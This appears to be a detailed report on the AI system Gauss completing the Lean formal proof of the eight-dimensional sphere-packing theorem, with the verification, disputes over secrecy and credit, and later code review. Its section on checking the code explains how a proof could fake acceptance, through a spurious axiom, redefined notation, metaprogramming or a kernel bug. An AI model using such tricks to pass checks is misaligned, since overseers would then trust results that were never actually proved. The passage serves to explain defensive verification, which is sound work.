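In its announcement, Math, Inc. writes that the sphere-packing team expected the eight-dimensional case to take six more months "with existing tools". The estimate does not appear in the maintainers' history or in the joint article, so we have only the company's word for it. It seems plausible, and perhaps optimistic, since the team had been looking for a way around the arcs since at least June 2025 and had been discussing Poisson summation at packathons since October. But the maintainers had just begun using AI models on exactly these gaps. Comparing the six months directly with Gauss's five days would be misleading, because the team's estimate presumably included time for code review, and Gauss's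 proof still had to be reviewed.

### What kind of system Gauss is

Scientific American describes Gauss as an agent-based language model. As well as answering prompts with text, such a model can use tools and respond to the results, so it can write a Lean proof, run Lean, read the error messages and try again.

Lean suits this way of working because it gives exact feedback at every step. Suppose an agent is given the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, with `sorry` in place of its proof. Lean can display the assumptions (`m` and `n` are even) and the goal (`m + n` is even). If the agent unpacks the assumptions into `m = a + a` and `n = b + b`, then tries `a` as the number whose double is `m + n`, the tactic `omega` fails because `m + n = a + a` doesn't follow from the assumptions. The agent can then try `a + b`, which works. It can use the same process to prove a theorem about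 contour integrals, though it may first have to break the goal into dozens of smaller lemmas.

A wrong attempt therefore wastes computing time but doesn't damage the proof, and the system can run for days without anyone reading its output. But the feedback only covers proofs, so if an agent writes a poor definition or repeats a lemma that mathlib already has, Lean still accepts it.

Math, Inc. finished the project with a newer version of Gauss than the one that had filled 30 sorrys in the autumn. The Sphere Packing Project describes the new version as "significantly more powerful than the last one". Its run took five days, and the company told Hariharan on the morning of 30 January 2026 that Gauss had finished, so the run must have started by the 25th.

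The company has given two slightly different accounts of its aim. According to the announcement, it set out to complete the rest of the project. Poiroux told Scientific American that they had taken the eight-dimensional proof as a test, and that the complete formal proof "totally surprised" them. Both can be true, since the company could have aimed for the whole proof without expecting to get it.

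The five-day figure is calendar time. In Hariharan's thread, Anand Rao Tadipatri asked how long the run had taken and how far Math, Inc. had divided the work among parallel processes. Poiroux answered only the first question. A hundred copies of an agent running side by side for five days, for example, would use 500 days of machine time. Without the number of parallel processes or the cost, nobody outside the company can tell how much computation replaced the six months.

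### What people did

Eric Wieser, one of mathlib's maintainers, asked Poiroux in the same thread about four things that people might have done. Poiroux replied that a person had asked Gauss for three of them:

- **A newer version of Lean.** Gauss moved the project to Lean 4.28.0. Reservoir's *SpherePacking*, an entry in the online index of Lean packages, lists the project with a version of mathlib made for Lean 4.24. Names and definitions change between versions, so an upgrade usually breaks some existing proofs, which then need repair.
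- **A port to modules.** In Lean's newer module system, each file states which of its contents other files may use. Gauss converted the project's files to this form.
- **Corrections to `norm_numI`.** This is the team's tactic for arithmetic with complex numbers.

Poiroux added that nobody had told Gauss how to do these things. On the fourth point, he said the company had left the blueprint unchanged and given no mathematical hints, which he contrasted with Gauss's earlier formalization of the strong prime number theorem. He did not say whether the three requests came during the five days or while the company was tidying the code afterwards.

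The team kept changing the main version after Gauss took its copy, so the two sets of changes conflicted in places. Poiroux resolved these conflicts by hand and took the blame for mistakes in the result.

None of this supplies a mathematical idea, and if the company's own account is accurate, Gauss found the missing proofs without help during the run. Wieser asked for a history that would separate Gauss's changes from Poiroux's. Poiroux gave the number of the starting version but said he could share nothing further about the history. Wieser then explained that he meant a simplified record, with all of Gauss's changes in one step and the conflict resolution in another, which would have kept the intermediate work private. There is no reply in the thread.

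Gauss cannot have transcribed the blueprint line by line. The blueprint stayed unchanged, and its text contains mistakes that no Lean proof could reproduce, such as the reversed second inequality that Birkbeck and colleagues print and the rescaling of the magic function in the wrong direction. Either the team's Lean code already had the correct versions, or Gauss worked them out.

### The proof and its 161 new definitions

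At the end of the five days, `SpherePacking.MainTheorem` had a proof with no `sorry` in it or in anything it depended on. One of Gauss's extra results, the finite-dimensionality theorem for modular forms at other levels, disappeared when Math, Inc. shortened the code. On the day of the announcement, Birkbeck mentioned that he would like the theorem in mathlib eventually, and Poiroux restored it within the hour.

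The project's own main version did not change. On 26 February, three days after the announcement, Martin Dvořák found a `sorry` there in place of the proof of the main theorem and asked which version he should read. Birkbeck directed him to pull request 341, which contains Gauss's proof.

Birkbeck had by then tried to find out which new definitions Gauss had introduced. The pull request was too long to check by eye, so he asked Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, for a list. It found 161. He had not verified the count, but he looked through the list briefly and thought that most of the definitions were basic. One of them is this (the comment is an addition):

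```lean
-- the complex numbers with positive real part
@[expose] public def rightHalfPlane : Set ℂ := {u : ℂ | 0 < u.re}
```

The words `@[expose] public` belong to the module system and make the definition usable in other files. The rest names a set that a person would probably have written out where it was needed. Another of the 161 definitions names the factor e^(πiuz), which appears in all the integrals with the squared length ‖x‖² as u. The half-plane is probably defined to help extend the double-zeroes formula to short distances, because one can do that by treating the integrals as functions of complex u, and the half-plane is a natural region for those functions.

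When people add an important definition in Lean, they usually prove a set of basic lemmas about it, which Lean users call its API, so that later proofs can use the lemmas instead of the definition's details. Buzzard pointed out that definitions without an API arguably make proofs harder to write, since the only way to prove anything about them is to unfold them again. He asked whether Gauss had developed an API for any of its definitions.

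Birkbeck had found one case so far, `cuspWidth`. It measures how far to the right one must move z before the forms of a given level repeat. The distance is 1 at level 1 and 2 for the fourth powers of the theta functions, which is why their series contain powers of q^(1/2). Gauss had proved that this width is positive and a few similar facts. But mathlib already had a better version of the definition, which covers groups of matrices with real entries, while Gauss's covers only matrices with whole-number entries. Birkbeck thought it was still hard for AI systems to state things more generally than the task requires.

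None of the 161 definitions appears in the statement of the main theorem, so they matter only to someone who wants to understand the proof or reuse parts of it.

### Why the line counts disagree

Published figures for the size of the formalization range from 20,000 to 500,000 lines. Most of them are consistent with each other because they cover different code.

| Lines | Source | What the figure measures |
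|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Hariharan and colleagues | the project before Gauss's run |
| 80,000 | Hariharan and colleagues | the eight-dimensional project when Gauss had completed the proof |
| 60,000 | Hariharan and colleagues | the same project after Gauss's code had been shortened (pull request 341) |
| 50,000 | Birkbeck, in the thread opened by Hariharan | the size of the pull request, probably counting only added lines |
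| 70,000 | Math, Inc. | the eight-dimensional project before the 24-dimensional proof was added |
| 120,000 | Poiroux, in Scientific American | the 24-dimensional proof |
| 200,000 | Math, Inc. | both proofs, as released |
| 500,000 | Math, Inc. | both proofs at their largest, before the company shortened them |

The first three figures are the best guide to the eight-dimensional work. They describe the same project at three moments, and Poiroux is among those who reported them. Gauss added about 60,000 lines in five days, and the cleanup removed about 20,000.

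Birkbeck's figure of 50,000 lines would be consistent with the project's growth from 20,000 to 60,000 lines if the pull request added 50,000 lines and deleted 10,000. GitHub counts a changed line as one deletion and one addition. The pull request certainly deleted some lines, because Thomas Browning had noticed that whole folders had replaced some of the team's files.

The company's figure of 70,000 is between 80,000 and 60,000, so it may come from a count made partway through the cleaning. Adding Poiroux's 120,000 for the second proof gives 190,000, which is close to the announced total of about 200,000.

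In the April talk, Loeffler gave 200,000 lines for the eight-dimensional proof alone, "slimmed down to 50,000". The 200,000 doesn't match the other figures and is probably the total for both proofs, while the 50,000 is probably the size of the pull request. The peak of 500,000 lines is harder to explain. If the eight-dimensional project never exceeded 80,000 lines, at least 420,000 of them belonged to the 24-dimensional proof, which the company then cut by more than two thirds.

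The team had written its 20,000 lines in a little under two years, or roughly 900 a month, while Gauss wrote 12,000 a day. This difference in speed is a poor measure of how much mathematics each contributed. Hariharan and colleagues explain that Gauss often repeated the same pattern where a person would have extracted a common lemma. It also proved special cases of results that were already in mathlib, such as the Fourier transforms of particular bell curves. In a project meant for reuse, a shorter proof is normally better, and Hariharan and colleagues report that generating the proof was easier than cutting it from 80,000 lines to 60,000.

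### How much Gauss depended on the human work

Avigad wrote that Gauss's success "was built on almost two years of creative work, scaffolding, and planning". Hariharan and colleagues, including Poiroux, agree that Gauss used the team's Lean code and blueprint directly. It is unclear how much of this Gauss needed. Math, Inc. soon had a second case to compare, when Gauss formalized the proof that the Leech lattice gives the densest packing in 24 dimensions.

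The 24-dimensional proof had no blueprint. Poiroux said that they "only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else", meaning the article by Cohn, Kumar, Miller, Radchenko and Viazovska. According to the announcement, Gauss also searched the literature when necessary. Gauss finished in two weeks. The company may not have counted on this, since its chief executive, Jesse Han, asked Hariharan on 30 January for help with the 24-dimensional case. The maintainers do not say what help he wanted or whether they gave any.

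On its face, the result suggests that Gauss could have managed the eight-dimensional proof without a blueprint too. However, the proof in 24 dimensions follows the one in eight very closely:

| | Dimension 8 | Dimension 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest distance between lattice points | √2 | 2 |
| Double zeros of g at | √4, √6, √8, … | √6, √8, √10, … |
| Rescaling for the linear programming bound | f(x) = g(√2 · x) | f(x) = g(2x) |
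| Factor from the Fourier transform of e^(πi‖x‖²z) | z⁻⁴ | z⁻¹² |
| Power of z + 1 in the first integral for a | 2 | 10 |
| Paths of integration from | −1, 1 and 0 to i, and i to infinity | the same |

The proof of the Fourier property that had held the team up substitutes w = −1/z in the first integral for a. In 24 dimensions, this turns z⁻¹² into w¹², (z + 1)¹⁰ into (w − 1)¹⁰ · w⁻¹⁰, and dz into w⁻² dw. The powers of w cancel because 12 − 10 − 2 = 0, just as they cancel in eight dimensions because 4 − 2 − 2 = 0. This leaves an integral along the same kind of path, ending at the same awkward point on the real line. The 24-dimensional weight also shrinks exponentially high above the real line, so an argument that moves the path in one dimension will work in the other with few changes. Once Gauss had proved the eight-dimensional version, it had a worked example in Lean.

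Much of the other code needed no adaptation. The team had defined `SpherePacking d` and stated the linear programming bound for every dimension d. Poisson summation, the reduction to periodic packings and the step from one variable to many are also general results. The weights in 24 dimensions are again built from E₂, E₄, E₆, Δ and the theta functions, so the identities Birkbeck and Lee had formalized were available.

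Some of the work was new. Lean needed a definition of the Leech lattice and a proof that its nonzero points have length at least 2, which takes more than the short parity argument for E8. The weights are longer expressions, and so are the inequalities they have to satisfy. (Lee's paper proves the inequalities for 24 dimensions as well, so a literature search could have led Gauss to an algebraic proof, though Math, Inc. does not say which proof it used.)

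In 2016, five of the mathematicians needed only a week to get from eight dimensions to 24, but nobody concluded that they could have solved the 24-dimensional problem as quickly without Viazovska's idea. Likewise, Gauss's two weeks of work are good evidence that by February it could turn a research paper into Lean without a detailed plan, at least when a closely related proof was already in the library. They are much weaker evidence of how it would have done in January with Viazovska's paper and mathlib alone.

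It is also hard to tell from the times how much the blueprint helped. Gauss took almost three times as long on the second proof, which had no blueprint, and wrote about twice as much code. But that proof is also harder, and the amount of computing used in each run is unknown.

The human work settled the exact statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it, and gave Gauss a route through the proof with much of the theory of modular forms already in place. It also left Gauss some difficulties, such as the arcs that resulted from Hariharan's choice of square paths. It is harder to say how many days the work saved. It is also uncertain how closely Gauss followed the route, since Hariharan and colleagues were still comparing its code with the blueprint when they wrote their article.

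Running Gauss on the eight-dimensional theorem without the team's code and blueprint would measure their contribution more directly. Math, Inc. has not described such a run, and a fair one would now be hard to arrange because the finished proof is public and a system that searches the literature could find it.

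## How the completion was disclosed, checked and credited

After Math, Inc. stopped sending pull requests in late November 2025, the maintainers assumed it had lost interest, and they continued their own work. In December they publicly invited AI companies to take part. Around 28 January 2026, Hariharan spoke remotely at a workshop in Aarhus about using language models to prove that periodic packings are enough. By then Gauss was partway through its five-day run or had already finished it.

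Jesse Han, Math, Inc.'s chief executive, emailed Hariharan at 10 p.m. on 29 January to say he would be in Pittsburgh the next day and to suggest a coffee. Hariharan arranged to meet in the morning and invited Avigad. According to The Sphere Packing Project's published history, Han first asked for help with the 24-dimensional case. Hariharan suggested finishing dimension eight first, and Han told him that Gauss had finished it. Avigad, who seems to have missed the meeting, recalls Hariharan appearing at his office door, "looking pale", with the news.

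The result stayed private for another 24 days. While the maintainers examined the code in a private repository, Gauss also completed the 24-dimensional proof. Once they were satisfied that the code was legitimate, the maintainers agreed to make a joint announcement with the company, and did so on 23 February.

Gauss had its sorry-free proof by 30 January, and this delay explains why many accounts date the completion too late. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) places it in late February. Hariharan and colleagues also date the formal verification to February, which is reasonable if "verification" includes the checks people made afterwards.

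### Checking code that nobody on the team had written

The kernel's acceptance of Gauss's proof was not enough, because the code in a Lean project can affect what reaches the kernel and what the theorem's symbols mean. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This is a sensible precaution even if nobody intends to cheat, because a system that keeps trying until Lean accepts its code might find a loophole, and Lean's feedback would look the same as for a real proof.

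The maintainers checked that Gauss had not modified any of the definitions. If it had removed the division by 2 from `SpherePacking.balls`, for example, the balls could overlap and the main theorem would have a short, worthless proof. Comparing the definitions with the originals rules out such changes, but it cannot reveal mistakes the team made in the originals. DeDeo and Duede recall an early formalization of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, in the proof checker Isabelle. No number satisfied its incorrect definition of "prime", so the theorem was vacuously true.

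The usual way to test definitions is to prove simple facts that should follow from them, such as that no packing has a density above 1. Hariharan told DeDeo and Duede in an email on 17 February, six days before the announcement, that such tests are not foolproof and that "sometimes things don't get caught till you try something very bizarre or very deep".

#### Axioms

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and any file can declare a new one. Two declarations would therefore have been enough to "finish" the project:

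```lean
-- assume the result
axiom shortcut : SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density

-- derive it from the assumption
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
    SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density := shortcut
```

This contains no `sorry`, and the kernel would accept it, because the theorem does follow from the axiom. To detect the trick, one asks Lean for every axiom that the theorem depends on, directly or through other results:

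```lean
#print axioms SpherePacking.MainTheorem
```

The answer should contain only Lean's three standard axioms:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that has one.
- `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat related objects as equal, as when ½ and 2/4 count as the same fraction.

The list would also include `shortcut`, or `sorryAx` if any result in the chain relied on a `sorry`. The maintainers found only the standard axioms.

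Their finding also means that the kernel must have checked every calculation in Gauss's proof. Lean can instead run a long calculation as an ordinary compiled program, which is much faster, and accept the answer without having the kernel check it. A proof that does this depends on an extra axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, which is absent from Gauss's proof. A formalization that followed Viazovska's original proof of the two inequalities might have used this method, because her proof relied on a computer calculation.

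#### Tricks in the metaprogramming

Metaprogramming means writing programs that produce or change Lean code. Tactics such as `omega` are programs of this kind, and a project can add its own. Metaprogramming also allows at least two kinds of deception. A file could redefine the symbol ≤ so that `5 ≤ 3` is trivially true, and then prove it. Or a program could use low-level functions to add a theorem to Lean's records without sending a proof to the kernel.

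The maintainers looked for such tricks but describe their checks as "cursory". They could not reject all metaprogramming, because the project had useful tactics of its own. Gauss had changed one of them, `norm_numI`, at a person's request.

They then brought in David Renshaw, who had contributed to the project since the previous autumn and was the first "Innovation Engineer" at the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics. Renshaw made several manual checks, which the maintainers do not describe, and ran the code through a program called lean4checker. The manual checks almost certainly did not cover every line, since Birkbeck still needed an AI agent to list the new definitions after the announcement.

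When Lean builds a project, it saves the definitions and proofs in files. lean4checker reads these files and rechecks the proofs with Lean's kernel, without running the project's tactics. It would catch a theorem saved without a valid proof, but not a symbol whose meaning had been changed, because a theorem like `5 ≤ 3` can have a valid proof if ≤ is given a new meaning.

The manual recommends a stricter tool, comparator, for high-risk cases such as proof competitions with large rewards. A person writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file, and comparator confirms that the submission proves exactly that statement. It also builds the project in an isolated environment (a sandbox), because building a Lean project runs its code, which could tamper with the computer. The maintainers do not list comparator among their checks. This probably matters little, since the statement is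 one line long and they had confirmed that the definitions behind it were unchanged. A deceptive change would have had to be in the notation or in an imported file.

#### A flaw in the kernel

lean4checker and comparator both rely on Lean's kernel, and in 2026 Ramana Kumar discovered a serious bug in it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the notes for the version that fixed it on 28 July, explains that a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. Comparator gave no protection. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that an attacker could combine it with a different bug in nanoda, which its developers had only just fixed.

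The checks in February used earlier versions of the kernel, which may well have had the flaw. Nothing suggests that Gauss's proof relies on the flaw, and Viazovska had already proved the theorem in 2016. Checking the formal proof with the repaired kernel and the current version of nanoda would remove most of the remaining doubt.

### Whether Gauss formalized Viazovska's proof

Even if all these checks were perfect, they would show only that Viazovska's theorem has a formal proof, not that this proof follows hers. DeDeo and Duede explain the difference with a faulty version of Euclid's argument that there is no largest prime. Suppose that N is the largest prime, and let M be the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to N, plus 1. The faulty argument concludes that M is prime because it is not divisible by any number from 2 to N, but N = 5 gives M = 121 = 11 × 11. Lean can easily confirm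 that there is no largest prime, but that doesn't repair this argument.

DeDeo and Duede write that a formal proof must also follow the steps of a particular argument to confirm it. They point out that people who formalize a proof tend to divide it into many small results, whose statements a reader can compare with the original. Viazovska's paper has 12 theorems and propositions, 65 numbered formulas and perhaps 20 definitions. The team's Lean code had about 1,362 separately stated definitions and results just before Gauss completed it.

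DeDeo and Duede describe three kinds of evidence that a formal proof matches an informal one:

- **Structure.** A reader can compare the two step by step. The sheer volume of Gauss's code made this slow, and Hariharan and colleagues add that they might still replace parts of it with new proofs.
- **Origin.** It helps to know that someone wrote the formal proof by following the informal one. Gauss had the team's blueprint, but Poiroux declined to share the history of its run, so outsiders can't see which passages it followed.
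- **Explanation.** Each proof may help people understand the other, but only if someone studies them together.

The day after the announcement, Renshaw proposed in the thread Hariharan had opened that the project's leaders write a commentary on Gauss's proof. Renshaw had enjoyed similar expert commentaries on the games of AlphaZero, a chess-playing AI system.

### The objections to how Math, Inc. worked

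The sharpest public criticism came from Avigad, in an essay dated 3 March. He is Hariharan's doctoral adviser and directs the institute where Renshaw works, so he was close to the events but not neutral. The maintainers are milder in their own history, where they say they were shocked, call the result extraordinary and hope to "find common ground" with the company.

Avigad's first complaint is that Math, Inc. contributed openly in November and then went silent, "choosing to work in secret". The team had welcomed AI-generated code but had not expected a company to use large amounts of computing power to finish the project for a "splashy result". He quotes Matt Ballard's phrase for this, "drive-by proving". The maintainers thank Ballard among their supporters.

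The problem was that Math, Inc. took on all the remaining work without telling the people who were still doing it. A shared project depends on people knowing who is working on what, which is why volunteers reserved tasks. Nobody was complaining that the company had used AI or the team's public code. The 24 days of private checking prolonged the problem, because anyone who had not heard the news might still have been working on a result that Gauss had proved. But by then the maintainers had a good reason to wait, since they did not yet know whether the proof was genuine.

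According to Scientific American, the team had planned to base an undergraduate thesis on part of the formalization. "But that's how it is, I guess. AI is disruptive," Hariharan told the magazine. The thesis was probably Tito Sacchi's, since Sacchi was leading the work on the double-zeroes formula and was about to start a bachelor's thesis under Viazovska. The team had kept the whole repository private from September 2024 to June 2025 to protect Hariharan's own master's project, but it had no chance to protect this thesis. The maintainers still expected Sacchi to start the thesis soon, so Gauss had not ended the plan, although it had presumably changed what was left to prove.

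Credit was another worry. Most of the team were early in their careers, and a press release that presented the proof as a success for AI alone would have denied them recognition for nearly two years of work when they most needed it.

Avigad was more worried that the company would declare the project finished. He calls the formalization, on its own, "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. Gauss's code still needed a lot of revision before it could help people understand the proof or build on it. The project's leaders feared that nobody would have a reason to do this work once someone else had taken credit for completing the proof.

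"Close to worthless" is a fair description of how much the result added to certainty about the theorem, but it is less fair to the result as a test of AI, which Poiroux says is what the company wanted. A theorem that everyone already believes is useful for such a test because, if the system fails, the mathematics is not to blame. The two sides mostly agreed about what Gauss had proved but wanted different things from it.

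### Poiroux's explanation

Auguste Poiroux, one of the company's founders, gave its side in the same article. He said that the small team had set Hariharan's project aside to improve Gauss, then tried the new version on the eight-dimensional proof as a test and was surprised to get the whole of it. "In the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences," he said. He acknowledged that outsiders could have thought the company was hiding its progress on purpose, and promised that it would be more careful. (The exact wording of the quotations in this article may not be reliable. It first appeared in German in *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, and the English version is a translation made with the help of AI.)

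Poiroux's explanation fits the silence in December, when the company may have had nothing new to report, better than it fits the last days of January. Math, Inc. copied the project's code to start the run, and it could easily have sent the maintainers a short message then. If the company saw the run as a test that would probably fail, it may have thought there was nothing to announce. Poiroux and Avigad still disagree about whether the secrecy was deliberate, but neither disputes that the maintainers knew nothing until the proof was complete.

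Poiroux was also a doctoral student at EPFL, Viazovska's university, and Hariharan and colleagues list him under both EPFL and Math, Inc. The listing for Viazovska and Poiroux's joint talk about the formalization, an *IC Colloquium* at EPFL, gives only EPFL as their affiliation, although Poiroux's summary refers to his work "at EPFL and Math, Inc." DARPA, the American defence research agency, put money into the development of Gauss through its expMath programme.

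Poiroux's two roles make it harder to describe the events as a dispute between a university project and an outside company. They also meant that he had an academic connection with the project's founder while his company was working on the proof in private. Neither side suggests that the team learned anything early through this connection.

### What the two sides agreed

Several prominent members of the Lean community helped the project's leaders decide how to respond. Avigad reports that Math, Inc. then worked with the leaders to ensure that the announcements gave the team appropriate credit, and promised to work openly with them to bring the code up to the project's standards. He describes the community as "cautiously optimistic". He adds that one could say the organisers were making the best of a bad situation, or that everyone was learning how to use AI well in mathematics.

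In its announcement, Math, Inc. writes that it "helped formally verify" the results. It names Hariharan and Viazovska as the project's founders, and credits them, Birkbeck, Lee, Ma and Mehta with a detailed blueprint and "an extensive codebase". It also addresses Avigad's main worry: "A formal proof that compiles without errors is not the end of the story." But it goes straight from the first collaboration in November to its decision to complete the project, and does not mention that the maintainers did not know about this decision.

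The announcement also gives the human contributors less credit when it describes the project's scale. The company writes that with Gauss, "a three-week effort now reaches a scale that, until very recently ...". The three weeks cover only Gauss's two runs, of five days and two weeks, but the 200,000 lines include what remained of the code that people had written over almost two years, which Gauss had relied on.

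By April, Poiroux was a co-author of the article by Hariharan and colleagues. It lists Hariharan first and everyone else alphabetically, so the order doesn't show how much Poiroux or the others contributed. Gauss is not an author, although the maintainers thank their "human and AI" contributors in their history. Hariharan and colleagues attribute the scepticism about systems like Gauss to an "initial misalignment" between what the system did and what the project was for. They also hope that working together in public will lead AI companies to take the aims of such projects more seriously. By signing the article, Poiroux, a founder of Math, Inc., accepted in print that Gauss's route did not fully meet the team's objectives.

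### How others described the result

EPFL presents the formalization as a collaboration between mathematicians and AI tools, in which Gauss played "a decisive role" by "helping to complete certain intermediate steps". This understates Gauss's role, since Gauss proved everything still missing, including the main theorem. EPFL also attributes more than 200,000 lines to the 24-dimensional proof alone, although that is roughly the total for both proofs. It doesn't mention the dispute, or that one of the company's founders was an EPFL student.

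In early March, IEEE Spectrum also emphasised cooperation, with the headline *Watershed Moment for AI–human Collaboration in Math* (2026). Scientific American paid more attention to the conflict. It said the mathematical community's response was "muted", partly because the project had not gone the way many experts had hoped.

The team was less visible in other coverage. Live Science ran a headline saying that AI "just verified a proof". Strictly speaking, Gauss wrote the formal proof and Lean's kernel, which is not an AI system, verified it. The Spectator Australia reported that Math, Inc. had announced in March that its systems had verified Viazovska's 24-dimensional proof. This omits Viazovska's four co-authors and the people who had written the Lean code that Gauss built on.

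Readers could get the same impression from the company's own page. On 2 March someone posted a link to Math, Inc.'s announcement on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One reader, who said they were not an expert, took it to mean that Gauss had formalized the proof "entirely autonomously". Three days later another reader replied with the passage in which Avigad describes the human work behind the formalization.

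## Reviewing and merging the code after February 2026

On 24 February, the day after the announcement, the team held a special packathon to answer questions about Gauss's proof and plan the remaining work. Hariharan reported on Zulip that pull request 341, which contains the proof, was too long to merge. The team had turned it into a draft so that nobody could merge it by accident, so Martin Dvořák still found a `sorry` in place of the main theorem's proof two days later.

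The project's rules require a reviewer to approve every pull request, so the proof could not be merged just because it was correct. Birkbeck estimated that this pull request was about 50,000 lines long. At 500 lines a day, a reviewer would need 100 working days to read it. Merging it unread would have made the maintainers responsible for code that none of them understood. Lean and mathlib change often, and when an update breaks a proof, someone has to understand the proof well enough to repair it.

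### The plan of 24 February

Under the plan that Hariharan summarised, Math, Inc. would split the pull request into three smaller drafts that matched the maintainers' specialities: modular forms for Birkbeck, the magic function for Hariharan and the inequalities for Lee. The team did not intend to merge these drafts either. Volunteers would take pieces out of them as follows:

1. A volunteer chooses a theorem, or a few closely related ones, from one of the three drafts.
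2. The volunteer checks and edits the code, shortens it where possible, and submits it as a new pull request together with the matching changes to the blueprint.
3. A maintainer reviews the new pull request and merges it.
4. Math, Inc. updates the draft to take account of the merged code.

Each new pull request was to be a few hundred lines long and never more than 1,000. Anyone who added a definition also had to include the basic lemmas about it and, ideally, say where the proof used it. Volunteers were to name Gauss as a co-author unless they had discarded its work and written a new proof.

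Hariharan joked that he had told Poiroux "thank you for your time, not interested". He planned to go back to reviewing the pull requests that people had submitted before the announcement, and to merge any that were better than Gauss's version. So the older work, including Sacchi's unmerged proof of the double-zeroes formula, could still be merged.

The plan made each review manageable, but splitting 50,000 lines into pull requests of 300 lines each would produce about 170 of them. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and this project had gone from number 105, the first from the wider community, to 341 in about eight months. At that pace, another 170 would take several months, although editing would shorten the code and so reduce the number of pull requests.

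The work also needed volunteers. Avigad reports that the project's leaders had worried that nobody would have a reason to do it once a company had taken the credit. The plan gave volunteers pull requests in their own names. But many had joined to prove something new, and editing a finished proof may have appealed to them less.

### Three parts that depend on each other

Poiroux tried to make the three drafts and reported on 26 February that he had run into difficulties, two of them technical. The main version used Lean 4.27.0, while Gauss's code used 4.28.0. Gauss had also converted its files to Lean's newer module system, and a file that uses this system cannot import one that doesn't. Lean would therefore reject a Gauss file copied into the main version if it imported one of the team's older files. Poiroux proposed moving the main version to Lean 4.28.0 and then to modules, as Lee had already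 suggested, before anyone made the drafts. He offered to automate the conversion.

The other difficulty was that the three parts depended on each other, partly because of the mathematics. For instance, the proof that *a* decays fast needs an estimate for φ₀, which is built from modular forms. Gauss had also introduced new definitions and lemmas in one part and used them in another, so a draft containing only one part would not compile.

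Poiroux saw two ways to deal with this:

- **Route A** would make the drafts as independent as possible. Wherever one part needed something from another, its draft would contain a placeholder. Files that all three parts needed, such as the one for `norm_numI`, might get pull requests of their own.
- **Route B** would stack the drafts, with the magic function building on modular forms and the inequalities building on both. This was easier and more natural, but the team could not merge anything from the later drafts until the modular forms were in.

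Snir Broshi, another participant, pointed out that the packathon had already recommended something like Route A, with a `sorry` for each missing result. He asked whether the parts shared definitions or only theorems. The difference matters because a theorem with a `sorry` still has an exact statement, which is all that other proofs need. A definition with a `sorry` has no content:

```lean
-- some real number, but nobody has said which
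noncomputable def width : ℝ := sorry

-- so the proof of this needs a placeholder too
theorem width_pos : 0 < width := by sorry
```

If `width` were defined, someone could prove `width_pos` later without affecting any file that used it. With a placeholder for the definition, the only provable facts about `width` are those that hold for every real number. Broshi suggested stating the shared theorems without mentioning any part's own definitions, so that each definition would be used only within its own part.

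Birkbeck agreed that the move to modules should come first. After that, he wanted as many small pull requests as possible, which the maintainers could sort by subject later. He thought chains of dependent pull requests were unavoidable, but that reviewers could work their way up a chain. This was closer to Route B, though with much smaller steps. It also changed the plan from two days earlier, since the three large drafts were no longer essential.

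### The quality of Gauss's code

In their history, the maintainers praise the quality of Gauss's code for a project of this scale, but write that it is "still not quite where we'd like it to be" (The Sphere Packing Project). Loeffler, who had worked on modular forms with Birkbeck, called the code "not brilliant (but not terrible either)" in slides for a talk in April.

One complaint was that Gauss introduced definitions without supporting lemmas. For example, it defined `bContourWeight` as the factor e^(πiuz). A person who named this factor would probably also have proved, once, that its absolute value is e^(−πu·Im z) when u is real. Without such a lemma, every proof that needs the absolute value has to expand the definition and repeat the calculation, so the name saves only a little typing. Hariharan and colleagues write that a person would ordinarily have put the content of many of these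 definitions directly into the proofs.

The repeated patterns in Gauss's proofs cause a similar problem. Suppose ten proofs contain the same 30-line estimate. If a change in mathlib breaks it, someone has to fix it ten times instead of once in a shared lemma. The reader also has to compare the ten copies to find out whether they are the same.

Some of Gauss's proofs were very complex and ran to hundreds of lines, while others established facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. Hariharan and colleagues object to both, because long proofs are harder to maintain and take longer to compile, and proofs of known facts add duplication. In his thesis, Hariharan had avoided a single long proof by splitting his estimate for φ₀ into thirteen lemmas.

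Birkbeck's example of an insufficiently general definition, `cuspWidth`, is less serious than it sounds. This is the definition he posted in Hariharan's discussion thread (the comment is an addition):

```lean
-- Γ is a group of whole-number matrices; G Γ is the same group as real matrices
public noncomputable def cuspWidth : ℝ := (G Γ).strictWidthInfty
```

Gauss's `cuspWidth` is mathlib's existing function `strictWidthInfty` under a second name, with a narrower range of uses. Its proof that the width is positive mostly consists of replacing the new name with the old one and citing mathlib's theorem. An editor could therefore delete `cuspWidth` and use mathlib's function directly, with little new mathematics. But noticing the duplication takes a person who knows this part of mathlib or a system that searches it well.

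Other AI-written proofs seem to have similar weaknesses. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with mathlib. A proof can be shortened by proving a repeated piece once and reusing it. Mathlib's proofs had already achieved 73% of the shortening available this way, compared with 31% for OpenAI's. Among proofs that used no automated tactics, the gap narrowed to 86% against 55%. OpenAI's proofs also contained many intermediate claims that served no purpose. Removing such claims would make 40% of OpenAI's proofs smaller, compared with 13% of mathlib's.

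These percentages are for OpenAI's systems and can't be applied exactly to Gauss. Aryal also found that OpenAI's proofs were longer than mathlib's mainly because they relied more on automated tactics, so length alone doesn't reliably indicate bad style.

### Whether other people can use it

Anyone who needs only the packing theorem can already use Gauss's code by building on the version in pull request 341 and citing `SpherePacking.MainTheorem`. The theorem's statement depends only on definitions that people wrote. How the proof is written doesn't matter for this purpose.

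Most later projects will probably need more than the final equality. Viazovska and her colleagues later proved that E8 is also universally optimal, meaning it minimises energy for a wide range of repulsive forces. Someone formalizing that theorem would want to reuse parts of the packing proof, such as the theory of quasimodular forms and the methods for moving paths of integration. They would have to find each part among tens of thousands of lines, check what its definitions mean and see whether it is general enough. If it is not, proving the result again may be quicker.

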